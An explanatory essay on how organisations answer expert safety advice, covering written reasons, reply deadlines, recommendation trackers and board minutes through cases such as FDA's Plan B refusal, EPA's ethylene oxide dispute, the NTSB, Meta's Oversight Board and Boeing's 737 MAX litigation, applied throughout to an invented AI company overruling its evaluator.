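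No court has applied this test to a company that overrules a safety evaluator, but by the same logic the company could not answer the evaluator's findings by citing its chief executive's confidence.

### Plan B

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best soon after sex, so delays in getting a prescription can make it less effective. In 2003 its maker asked the FDA to allow sales without one. Two advisory committees voted 23 to 4 in favour at a joint meeting, and the FDA's reviewers agreed, but Steven Galson, the acting head of the agency's drug centre, refused the application.

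Galson's written reasons seemed credible. He argued that girls under 16 are less mature than older teenagers, so data on older teenagers could not show how younger girls would behave if the pill were easier to get. Only 29 of the 585 people in the main study were aged 14 to 16, and none were younger. The FDA's head of paediatric therapeutics supported him on this point. Even a reviewer who favoured approval thought the sample was too small.

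*Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes what was unusual about the FDA's refusal of the Plan B application. The two office directors who would normally have signed the letter disagreed with the decision and did not sign. The FDA had never before refused this kind of application because of teenagers' cognitive development, and it had often applied data from older adolescents to younger ones. Committees considered 23 such applications from 1994 to 2004, and Plan B's was the only one the FDA refused after a favourable vote.

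The reviewers had also tried to answer Galson's concern. In the main study, 82% of those aged 16 or under took the second pill on time, against 78% of the older participants. The reviewers examined five other studies and found no sign of riskier behaviour. Galson replied that some of these studies had given participants more instruction than a shopper would get. But the reviewers had already checked the two largest and found that the instruction only summarised the leaflet in the packet.

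The order of events did more damage to the FDA's case than any single argument.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2003 | The committees vote 23 to 4 for approval |
| 15 January 2004 | Galson tells reviewers that the commissioner's office favours refusal |
| 18 February 2004 | Reviewers present the further studies to the commissioner |
| April 2004 | Reviewers finish their work and recommend approval |
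| 2 May 2004 | Galson asks a colleague for help with wording on adolescents' cognitive development |
| 6 May 2004 | Galson signs the refusal |

Galson told the GAO he was "90 percent sure" of the outcome in January, but had made the final decision only in the last few weeks. He also said nobody had told him to make it.

Campaigners had separately petitioned the FDA to make the pill available without a prescription, and they sued. Courts normally judge an agency's decision only on the file the agency compiled. In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York made an exception because the plaintiffs had made a strong showing of bad faith, and he read sworn testimony from FDA staff. One senior official testified that a superior had told her the White House was involved. Another testified that Galson had felt he had no choice.

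By then the FDA had allowed sales without a prescription to women of 18 and over. Its own scientists and senior officials thought 17-year-olds could use the pill safely too, but the commissioner said that pharmacists would find an age limit of 17 harder to enforce than one of 18. Judge Korman wrote that this justification "lacks all credibility". He set aside the FDA's denial of the petition and told the agency to reconsider. He also gave it 30 days to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription, according to *Tummino v. von Eschenbach* by the Center for Reproductive Rights, which brought the suit.

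The FDA decided in 2011 that the emergency contraceptive pill was safe to sell without restrictions, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency. Judge Korman struck down the remaining restrictions in April 2013, as FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013) reported. By his count, the effort to end the prescription requirement had lasted more than twelve years.

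### Ministerial directions

The British government has a simpler procedure that covers only departmental spending. The most senior official in each department is its "accounting officer", who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. The Treasury's handbook, *Managing Public Money*, requires that official to check that spending is lawful, meets standards of public conduct, gives value for money and can work in practice. If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails one of these tests, the official asks for a written direction. Once the minister signs it, the official carries it out and the minister answers for the decision. The official also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, and the department normally publishes the exchange.

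In April 2022, for example, the Home Office's top official, Matthew Rycroft, objected to a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda. He wrote that the evidence that the plan would deter others from crossing the Channel was too uncertain to show value for money. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, replied that it would be imprudent to let a lack of modelling delay the policy, and directed Rycroft to proceed. The next government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at £700 million.

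The method is attractive because neither the official nor the minister has to win the argument. A reader can see the objection, the answer and the name of the person who chose to go ahead. This suits cases where both sides accept the evidence but disagree about whether to take the risk. It is weaker where the official thinks the minister has the facts wrong, because the minister can sign a direction without rebutting anything. The tests also concern money, so a scientist's warning about safety would not trigger a direction by itself.

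### A list of contents, and a reason rewritten

These laws and cases suggest that written reasons should contain seven things. The first three come fairly directly from the court cases. The signature comes mainly from ministerial directions, and the rest go beyond what any of these laws plainly requires.

1. The advice, in the adviser's own words where possible, so that nobody can answer a weaker version of it, as the EPA did with its limit for plants.
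2. The exact point of disagreement, and whether it concerns the facts or the amount of risk to accept.
3. The evidence on that point, including the evidence against the decision. "More appropriate" and "substantial uncertainty" do not count.
4. The risk that the decision-maker is accepting, with a figure if anyone has one, and who would suffer the harm.
5. Any safeguards that replace the recommended ones, with a reason to think they will work here. The EPA's experience in Philadelphia and Los Angeles was with different controls.
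6. The name of the person who really decided, with a signature and a date. Galson signed the Plan B refusal, but the testimony suggested that the decision came from above.
7. What would reverse the decision, such as a test result or a number of incidents by a certain date.

The invented AI company from the start, whose evaluator asked for a four-week delay, can show the difference this makes. A weak reply might read:

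> We carefully considered the evaluator's feedback. Because its results are uncertain and our safeguards are strong, we are confident that the model is ready for release.

This leaves out the request for a delay, does not say what is uncertain, and has no author. An adequate version is longer and less comfortable to sign:

> On 20 May the evaluator reported that a simple rewording got malware help from our model in 6 of 50 attempts. It asked us to delay the release by four weeks, for a fix and a second test. I accept the finding but not the delay.
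>
> The evaluator tested the model without the filter that will protect the public version. We repeated the 50 attempts with the filter on, and one succeeded. The evaluator has seen this result and replied that 50 attempts are too few to rely on. That is fair, and the true rate could be as high as one in ten. We will therefore suspend any account after three failed attempts, and fix the weakness by 29 June.
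>
> I put the chance of a serious incident that the delay would prevent at 1%. The evaluator puts it at 3%. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. I am accepting this risk because a delay would cost us $50 million in broken contracts. I will withdraw the model if anyone publishes the rewording, or if we confirm ten cases of malware before 1 September.
>
> Chief executive, 28 May

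The added detail lets a reader check the argument. At one success in 50, if each attempt is independent, a user who keeps trying has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of getting through within 50 attempts. Suspending accounts after three failures cuts this to about 6% per account, so the company is relying heavily on users not opening new accounts. The evaluator would probably want to test whether they do.

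A reader can also object to the values behind the decision. The crude sum given earlier favours release even with the evaluator's figure of 3%. Someone outside the company might still think that avoiding broken contracts is a poor reason to expose other people to malware, and they can dispute that reason because it is written down in this version.

### Reasons written to fit the decision

People may decide first and find their reasons later, in which case a list of required contents will only produce better excuses. The Plan B case supports this concern. Galson was nearly sure of his decision in January but was still asking for help with the rationale four days before signing. Whether having to explain decisions improves them is a question for experiments, but dates and a fixed order of steps can help with the narrower problem of reasons that change after the event.

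Courts already use dates in this way. In the fine-particle case, the D.C. Circuit refused to consider an argument that the EPA first made in its legal brief. It also ignored a letter the scientific panel sent shortly after the administrator signed the rule. The record closed at the signature, so neither the agency nor its advisers could improve their arguments afterwards.

A company has no court to enforce such a cut-off, but it can send its signed reasons to the evaluator before the release, so that someone outside holds a copy. It can also write down, before testing starts, which results would justify a delay. An executive who sees such a result and releases anyway has to explain the change of mind. When executives start to lean one way, they can record that too, with their reasons. If Galson had done this in January 2004, the reviewers could have spent the next three months answering the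 argument he eventually used.

None of this shows when someone actually made up their mind. The minutes of the January meeting say Galson called refusal "recommended", while the reviewers wrote that he had told them it was settled. All of these documents were dated, but the GAO could only report that the accounts conflicted. Korman could establish more because witnesses testified under oath. A rule that the decision must follow the last review is also easy to satisfy, since a decision-maker can wait for the review and then sign a decision they made months before.

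But a reason can be wrong whatever the motive behind it, and a specific reason is easier to show to be wrong. Anyone could see that the reviewers had already checked the instructions in the two largest studies, without knowing what Galson privately thought. Anyone could also ask, without a witness from the White House, why a pharmacist who can check that a customer is 18 cannot check that she is 17.

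## Deadlines for replying, and tracking what happens next

Laws that require written reasons apply only once someone makes a decision, so a decision-maker who never answers the advice may never have to explain anything. Some organisations therefore set a deadline for replying and keep a public list of each recommendation and its outcome. US inspectors general have done this for decades, and their published records show where the method works and where it fails.

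### From draft report to management decision

An inspector general is an independent official inside a US government agency who audits it and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector sends the agency a draft report, and managers comment on it in writing. The inspector normally publishes their comments in the final report, with a reply to any objections, so readers can find the recommendation and the arguments for and against it in one document.

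The Inspector General Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, requires the inspector to send the final recommendation to the head of the agency and the relevant committees of Congress, and to post it online within three days. A related law gives the agency six months to make a "management decision" on an audit report, meaning its final answer to each finding and recommendation. The agency must finish whatever it has decided to do within twelve months of the report. Twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October, the inspector sends a summary to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress with comments. If the agency misses the twelve-month limit, the inspector lists the matter in every summary until the work is complete. When the inspector reports serious or flagrant problems, the agency head must forward the report to Congress within seven days.

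The White House budget office, OMB, sets the detailed rules in its Circular A-50. Its director replaced the 1982 version in *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up* (Young, 2024). Managers who agree with a recommendation must now say what they will do and by when. Managers who disagree must give reasons, including the legal basis if they think the law supports them. They generally have 180 days. Each agency also appoints a senior "follow-up official", who makes sure that managers answer and settles any disagreement they cannot resolve with the inspector.

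The definitions are the weak point. Under the circular, a recommendation can count as "resolved" once management has decided to do nothing about it, and under the Act that decision is also the "final action". An agency that refuses a recommendation on the last day of the sixth month has therefore met both deadlines. This is defensible, since the advice isn't binding and the file has to close eventually, but readers can't tell from "resolved" whether the agency accepted the advice.

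Congress has also made refusals a little harder to find. The twice-yearly summary once had to cover any "significant management decision with which the Inspector General is in disagreement". In December 2022 Congress replaced the list of required contents with a shorter one, which includes information on management decisions about earlier reports but has no separate item for disputed decisions.

### The ethylene oxide dispute

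Ethylene oxide is a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. The EPA concluded in 2016 that it causes cancer in people, and later identified 25 plants as high priorities because of the possible risk to their neighbours. By early 2020, federal or state officials had met residents near only nine of them.

On 31 March 2020 the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2020) recommended that the agency promptly inform people near all 25 plants. The EPA was still refining its risk estimates, but the inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, did not think this justified delaying meetings where residents could ask questions. He marked the recommendation "unresolved" until the agency produced an acceptable plan with dates. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, responded the same day in a press statement (EPA, 2020). He criticised the report's "tone and substance", said the inspector's staff had given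 no hint of unresolved issues at their last meeting, and asked O'Donnell to withdraw the report so that it could be updated.

The EPA's manual required the two sides to meet within 30 days, and they met on the 30th day. The agency offered to post quarterly progress reports on a website. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) supported the idea but said it was "not direct outreach". On 2 December the agency sent another written response, which quoted the recommendation in full (EPA, 2020). Two days later the official handling the dispute referred it upwards for a decision. The referral memo, which the EPA (2021) put online, records that the inspector's office and the EPA's air office could not agree, and includes a statement from each. Wheeler then closed the recommendation.

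The attachments were useful because they let each side describe its own case. But the appeal went to Wheeler, who had already taken a side by asking for the report's withdrawal on the day it came out. The appeal also took 248 days to reach him, although the OMB circular then in force allowed only six months for settling audit recommendations.

After the change of administration, O'Donnell (2021), in *Request to Reconsider the Audit Dispute Resolution Decision*, asked the EPA's acting head, Jane Nishida, to reopen the matter. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists the main papers in the dispute on one web page, which is more than most organisations offer. The list covers nearly eleven months but stops at O'Donnell's request of 22 February 2021, so it doesn't show how the dispute ended. In August 2022, under another administrator, the EPA started a round of public meetings about high-risk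 sterilising plants, but nothing on the list connects them to the recommendation.

That dispute was mostly about timing, but in another, two years later, the agency disputed the inspector's facts. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2022) called for the immediate removal of all detainees from the Torrance County Detention Facility in New Mexico, which held people for the immigration agency ICE. ICE refused. According to HSToday, it denied that the facility was understaffed, claimed that one of the inspector's photographs was staged and said the inspector had "ignored facts". Because ICE had put its objections in writing, others could check them against the agency's own records. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats found that ICE had told the contractor on 1 March 2022 that the facility was "repeatedly in violation" of detention standards.

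The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) repeated the call for removal in its full report that autumn and added 14 other recommendations. ICE agreed to those 14, so by a simple count it accepted 14 out of 15, but it refused the only one that would have moved people out.

### What the totals leave out

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) counted 78 resolved recommendations and 15 unresolved ones as of 31 May 2025. A recommendation is unresolved if the agency disagrees with it, has not sent a complete written reply, or has not agreed with the Office on a remedy, so at most 15 were outright refusals. The total number of refusals over the years is higher by an unknown amount, because once the agency's head closes a recommendation, as Wheeler did, it no longer counts as unresolved.

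The number of completed recommendations can mislead too. GAO (1992) examined four agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and found that managers sometimes reported work as complete before it was done and did not always keep documents to support the claim. GAO partly blamed Circular A-50, which did not make clear when an agency could close a recommendation. OMB did not replace the circular until 2024. Under the new version, Young (2024), the follow-up official should confirm with the inspector that the work is finished, but only "as appropriate", so managers can still decide for themselves whether their work is complete.

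### A safety board that grades the replies

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and has issued more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code does require the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department accepts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply in a free public database.

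It then grades the reply. These are the main grades in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Grade | When the NTSB gives it |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
| Open, acceptable response | The planned action would comply |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB thinks it worth asking again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked |
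| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has met the aim in another way |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient refused, and the NTSB accepts its reasons |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees, and the NTSB has no more evidence to offer |
| Closed, no response received | The recipient never replied |

Most other systems have no equivalent of the "Reconsidered" grade. Advisers are sometimes wrong, and a recipient may show that a proposed fix would not work or would cause new problems. The grade distinguishes refusals that persuaded the experts from those that did not, whereas Circular A-50 classes both as "resolved".

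In July 2019 the NTSB removed eight recommendations from its list of priorities. Six had led to action it found acceptable or better, one had been replaced by a newer recommendation, and it closed the last as unacceptable (NTSB, 2019). The NTSB also grades responses from recipients outside the department. In April 2026 it closed three recommendations to the aircraft maker De Havilland Canada after checking what the company had done, including a change to a maintenance manual, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

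An adviser that grades replies to its own advice has an obvious bias, and the NTSB does not have to pay for what it recommends, so its grade is best read as one party's opinion. The database also includes the recipient's reasons, which a reader who distrusts the grade can judge directly.

A failure to reply should also be given a status. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, marks a recommendation "unacceptable" if the recipient disagrees with it or has not responded after 270 days, so recipients can't get a better status by not replying.

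The Department of Transportation (2026) rewrote its procedures for answering the NTSB in July 2026, for the first time since 1994. It now replies to urgent recommendations within 30 days. Each of its agencies, such as the aviation regulator, must meet the NTSB at least quarterly and report serious disagreements to the department's policy office. These changes should help with recommendations that stall between two sets of middle managers.

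The new order also makes a less welcome change of wording. The law requires the Secretary to say if the department will "refuse" a recommendation, but the corresponding option in the order is to "identify barriers that prevent adopting" it. A refusal is a choice, whereas a barrier sounds like something outside the department's control. An official who thinks a safety rule is not worth its cost could now call the cost a barrier, and nobody would have to take responsibility for judging how much risk is acceptable. The statute has not changed, so the Secretary must still say if the department is refusing a recommendation.

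### A second round for nuclear safety

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Energy Department on safety at about 100 sites and buildings where the government makes nuclear weapons or stores the waste. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* requires the Secretary to answer the Board's advice twice.

1. The Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
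2. It publishes the final recommendation. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in public, and the Board can grant 45 more.
3. If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board must either reaffirm its advice or revise it.
4. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. For anything accepted, the Secretary sends the Board a plan within 90 days and should complete it within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

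If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides instead. This avoids the problem in the ethylene oxide case, where the appeal ended with the official who had originally objected.

The second round gives the Board a chance to answer the Secretary's reasons before they become final, which the FDA's advisers never had on aducanumab. In Recommendation 2020-1, issued in February 2020, the Board advised the Energy Department against loosening its nuclear safety rules, as the department had proposed. The department asked for more time to reply, and the Board granted it the next day (Leone, 2020, *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply to Recommendation*). The department accepted only part of the advice in June and issued the disputed rule in October. The Board did not reaffirm its advice until June 2021, because the law sets no deadline for the Board.

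By then a new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, had taken office, and she accepted the whole recommendation. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) includes the acceptance letter, dated 99 days after the Board's, though the law allows 30. Her acceptance was in effect a promise to study the advice. She still considered the October rule adequate and could not "commit to a specific outcome" in any future one. On one item, the department accepted the recommendation but denied that there was any underlying safety concern.

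In May 2026, more than six years after the recommendation, the Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that it had finished 11 of the 17 steps in its plan before October 2024. Three more were late, and the department had paused its work on safety standards to deal with presidential orders.

The same procedure can also end well. In 2019 the Board advised the department to fix safety problems at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) reports that the Board pressed for a formal yes or no that September. The department reported the work complete in January 2024. The Board then asked for a briefing on whether the changes had been effective, and closed the recommendation in January 2025 after hearing the results. This last check is rare, as most trackers record only whether somebody did the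 work.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-known company system of this kind. Its Oversight Board, a panel of outside lawyers, academics, journalists and others, reviews disputed decisions about what users may post. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations on wider policy, but must answer them publicly within 60 days.

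A reply can meet its deadline and still come too late to matter, as happened in Cambodia. In June 2023 the panel ordered Meta to take down a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened political opponents with violence, and Meta complied. The panel also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta declined in late August, within its deadline, saying that a suspension would not fit its policies. By then the campaign was over, because Cambodia had held its general election on 23 July.

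Meta sorts its replies into five groups: implementing a recommendation fully, implementing it in part, assessing whether it is feasible, already doing it, or taking no further action. Partial adoption can obscure how much of the advice was rejected. When the panel made 32 recommendations in 2022 about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, Meta agreed to 26 "in full or in part". It declined to publicly label the accounts of politicians and businesses that the programme protected, a step that would have let outsiders see who benefited.

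The Oversight Board keeps its own tally, separate from Meta's, and counts a recommendation as implemented only if published information demonstrates it. One category covers work that Meta says it has done, or was already doing, without publishing proof. Another covers recommendations that Meta "omitted, declined or reframed". In 2025 the Board said it had made more than 300 recommendations, and counted about three-quarters as implemented or in progress. That figure combines finished work with promises, so it is an upper limit on what users have gained.

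Neither Meta nor the panel is an ideal judge of what counts as "implemented". Meta can see its internal systems but wants to look responsive, while the panel wants to look influential and often can't see those systems. Publishing both tallies at least shows where they differ, and the panel's demand for public proof is a sensible way to settle the differences. AI developers that publish how many outside suggestions they adopted usually give only their own count.

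### Advisers who can lose their jobs

All these procedures depend on the adviser still being in post when the reply arrives. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including O'Donnell, in short emails that cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, but he gave none. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

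The following month OMB withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. The council's website, where the public can search their reports and open recommendations, went offline. OMB released part of the money after Republican senators objected. If the decision-maker controls the funding for a tracking system, the system can disappear even while the deadlines for replying stay the same.

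The routine work mostly continued. The EPA's list of 78 resolved and 15 unresolved recommendations came out eight months after O'Donnell's dismissal. The law also requires an acting inspector to tell Congress, within 15 days of a removal, what work was under way. The more likely damage is harder to measure, because an acting inspector who can be replaced by email has a reason to leave the most unwelcome recommendation out of the draft, and trackers only record recommendations that were made. The Energy Department still had an acting inspector general in November 2026, when that official was asked, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), to investigate the department's sweeping changes to its safety directives.

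Leaving seats empty on an advisory board can have the same effect as dismissing its members, as happened with the nuclear safety board. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that it fell to two in January 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* reports that it fell to one that October. The Spokesman-Review warned that in January 2026, after a year without a quorum, the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. The Secretary would then have no new recommendations to answer, and so no new deadlines to meet.

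The Board's access to information matters as much as tenure. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the Board's chair told Congress that it could not get unredacted reports from senior officials, schedules of highly hazardous work or operational databases. The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access", with narrow exceptions. The Department of Energy says it gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in fiscal 2025, but a large number of documents does not make up for the lack of the particular ones an inspector needs.

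### What a deadline cannot do

A deadline cannot make a decision-maker agree. Wheeler answered the inspector general several times and still closed the recommendation, and Granholm's department accepted advice that it partly disbelieved. A tight deadline may even encourage quick refusals, since a poorly explained "no" counts as on time while an honest reply that testing is still under way counts as late. The NTSB's grades discourage such refusals better than a stricter deadline would, because a poor reply gets a poor grade even if it is sent on day 20.

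A deadline also does not stop the decision-maker from acting before it expires. The Energy Department issued its rule while its disagreement with the Board was still open, and the Board's procedure did not require it to wait. Meta changed many of its content rules in January 2025 without first asking the Oversight Board for a policy opinion, so the 60-day deadline never applied.

A long deadline matters less for accident investigators, whose advice usually concerns equipment and practices that will be in use for years. If an airline regulator replies in 90 days, most of the benefit of a good recommendation is still to come. A one-off decision, however, may take effect before the reply is due. In the invented case of the AI company, the evaluator reported on 20 May and the company released the model on 1 June. Meta's 60-day deadline would have fallen on 19 July, and the Transportation Department's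 90-day deadline on 18 August. The chief executive could have met either deadline while replying weeks after the public began using the model.

An organisation can require itself to reply to the advice before it acts. British officials who ask for a ministerial direction do not spend the money until the minister has signed, and a company could likewise hold a release until it has sent the evaluator a written answer. The evaluator could then delay the release by reporting late, so the company would also have to set a deadline for the advice.

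## Board minutes and directors' recorded dissent

Someone has to enforce a rule that a company must answer its evaluator before a release. The chief executive may want to skip the answer, but the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board's minutes are the official record of what it considered and decided, and they are among the first documents shareholders ask for if they think the board failed.

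### Who writes the minutes, and why they are short

Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large US companies are incorporated, requires an officer of the company to record what happens at board meetings. That officer is usually the company secretary, often a lawyer on the general counsel's staff. The secretary takes notes and writes a draft, the chair and senior managers comment on it, and the directors approve it at their next meeting. So the person who drafts the record usually works for the executive whose plan the board was reviewing. A board that meets every two months may approve the minutes weeks after a product it discussed has gone on sale.

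Lawyers often advise keeping minutes short, which is sensible up to a point. A plaintiff can quote anything longer out of context, a secretary can easily misreport who said what, and directors may stop asking naive questions if they expect to see them in writing. But a typical short entry might read "Management presented the evaluator's findings. A discussion followed." Nobody could learn from it that the evaluator had asked for a four-week delay, or whether any director knew about the request.

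### The duty to oversee safety

Delaware directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must then act on what they learn from it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless.

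A shareholder's suit against directors got further than usual in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, killed three people in 2015. The company's directors met monthly and heard some reports on food safety, but the minutes gave no detail, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received test results showing listeria in some plants, but the court said the minutes reflected "no board-level discussion" of them (quoted in Skadden, 2019). The judges inferred that the board had no system for monitoring food safety and let the case go ahead.

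The court also noted that Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The directors heard some good news about safety, but important reports with worse news never reached them. Blue Bell was a private company, so the duty isn't limited to listed companies.

### What Boeing's records lacked

Two years later, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let the shareholders sue the directors, and relied heavily on what the company's records contained and what they omitted.

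| Date | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | The board approved the 737 MAX. The minutes covered market share and competition with Airbus. |
| 23 November 2018 | The directors had an "optional" call about the first crash. Nobody kept minutes. |
| 16–17 December 2018 | The agenda allowed five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. |
| 25 February 2019 | The board "decided to delay any investigation" until regulators had finished theirs, or until it thought one appropriate. |
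| 10 March 2019 | The second 737 MAX crashed. |
| 28–29 April 2019 | The board spent about two and a quarter hours on the aircraft. |

Before suing, the shareholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents from Boeing. Zurn held that if evidence that would help the directors was missing from these documents, it was reasonable to infer that it did not exist. David Calhoun, then the lead director, had told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. No minutes or agendas from November 2018 to March 2019 mentioned grounding, and Zurn treated Calhoun's statements as false.

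Boeing's lawyers pointed to an audit committee, factory visits and presentations that listed safety as an "enduring value". Zurn thought these fell well short of oversight. The directors had followed the aircraft's progress mainly to learn about production and sales, and had accepted the chief executive's assurances without pressing for more.

In 2013 Boeing's engineers proposed a feature to detect false sensor readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. The company's internal safety panel had no way of reporting to the board, so, according to the shareholders, the directors never had the chance to agree or disagree with the engineers.

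The judges in both cases were deciding only whether the shareholders could proceed, and at that stage judges assume that properly detailed allegations are true. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no trial tested whether the directors had discussed safety without writing it down. Even so, a company that can't produce a record of its board's discussion may have to pay a settlement or go to trial.

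Five days after the second crash, a director named Arthur Collins sent an email proposing that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, where he and Calhoun had both been directors, every board meeting began with product safety. The advice was good, and Zurn used it as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing all along. The email was damaging because the board had so little other evidence that it had overseen safety, though a cautious lawyer might see it as a reason to telephone instead of writing. If the minutes had recorded regular discussions of safety, the email would have looked routine. Weil Gotshal (2021) sensibly advised clients to document safety oversight in a form that the company can hand to shareholders.

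It is less clear how far these cases apply to AI. Pickle (2021) argues that Marchand set a much stricter standard for highly regulated industries such as food and drugs. AI developers have fewer rules to follow, so that standard may not apply to them. But a company that sells little except AI models would struggle to argue that their safety was a side issue.

Caremark gives directors a strong reason to make sure outside safety advice reaches them, but much less reason to follow it. A board that reads a warning, questions the people who wrote it and then decides to accept the risk has probably met its Caremark duty, provided it isn't knowingly breaking the law. A Caremark claim also belongs to the company and is for the company's own losses. Someone injured by an unsafe product would have to sue on other grounds.

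### Relying on experts, and rejecting them

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. A board that delayed a release on its evaluator's advice would be well protected if customers left and shareholders complained.

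A board that rejects expert advice can't defend its decision by saying it relied on the expert's report. It can still invoke the business judgment rule, under which judges generally don't second-guess directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. The minutes then matter more, because they are the best evidence that the directors understood what they were rejecting.

A board will often have a second opinion, perhaps from the company's own safety staff. Section 141(e) also covers reliance on that opinion, but the directors should record that they had both reports and why they preferred one. If the company commissioned the second report only after it disliked the first, a judge might well doubt that the directors relied on it in good faith. Reassurance from the chief executive is an even weaker defence, and the case against Boeing's directors went ahead although they had plenty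 of it.

### What shareholders can now see

Boeing's shareholders got their documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect company records. Delaware narrowed that right in *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025. According to Goodwin (2025), the act applies to demands made after 17 February 2025.

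The law now has a fixed list of the records that shareholders can normally get, including the minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers that directors received in connection with their decisions. The list excludes most emails. A court can order other specific records only if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves with "clear and convincing evidence" that they are essential (Cooley, 2025). If the company has no minutes, however, the court can order their "functional equivalent". According to Zeberkiewicz, who helped to draft the changes to the law, and Mammarella (2025), the company may also restrict how shareholders use or share what they receive.

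Good minutes now matter more to a company because they may be most of what a shareholder sees before suing. Shareholders probably couldn't get Collins's email today, at least at that stage. The change also creates an unhealthy incentive to keep critical reports from the board. A report that goes to the board with a decision is on the list of records shareholders can inspect, but one that stops with the chief executive generally isn't, and shareholders can hardly prove a compelling need for a report they have never heard of. Caremark creates an opposing incentive, because directors who never hear about safety could face a claim that they had no system for learning about it. A company could settle the matter with a simple rule that any outside recommendation to delay or restrict a release goes to the board in full.

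Companies can also withhold passages covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Having a lawyer in the room doesn't make the rest of the meeting privileged, and an evaluator's test results are not legal advice. Some companies have their lawyers commission sensitive studies so they can claim privilege later. This is a poor way to handle safety advice, because a company that keeps a report secret will find it hard to use it to show that it acted carefully.

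Legal privilege doesn't always keep records from shareholders either. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders see some privileged documents because they had shown good cause. Boeing recorded its decision to delay its investigation in an addendum summarising an update from its general counsel, and Vice Chancellor Zurn quoted the addendum.

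### Putting a dissent on the record

A board acts by majority vote, so its minutes may show only that it approved a release. Many US states base their company law on a template called the Model Business Corporation Act. Under section 8.24(d) of the template, the law treats a director who is present when the board acts as having agreed. The wording in the New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXVII Corporations, Associations, and Proprietors of Common Lands* gives directors three ways to avoid this:

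- They object at the start, or promptly on arrival, to holding the meeting or doing business at it.
- The minutes record that they dissented or abstained.
- They give written notice of their dissent or abstention to whoever is chairing before the meeting ends, or to the company immediately afterwards.

If shareholders sue the directors who approved a release, a director who argued against it for an hour but left no record of dissent is in the same position as the rest. A one-line note of dissent handed to the chair would have changed that, even if the secretary left the dissent out of the minutes. Pennsylvania's law for nonprofit corporations also lets directors challenge minutes that omitted their dissent, if they act promptly. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* makes explicit that directors who vote for an action can't dissent from it later.

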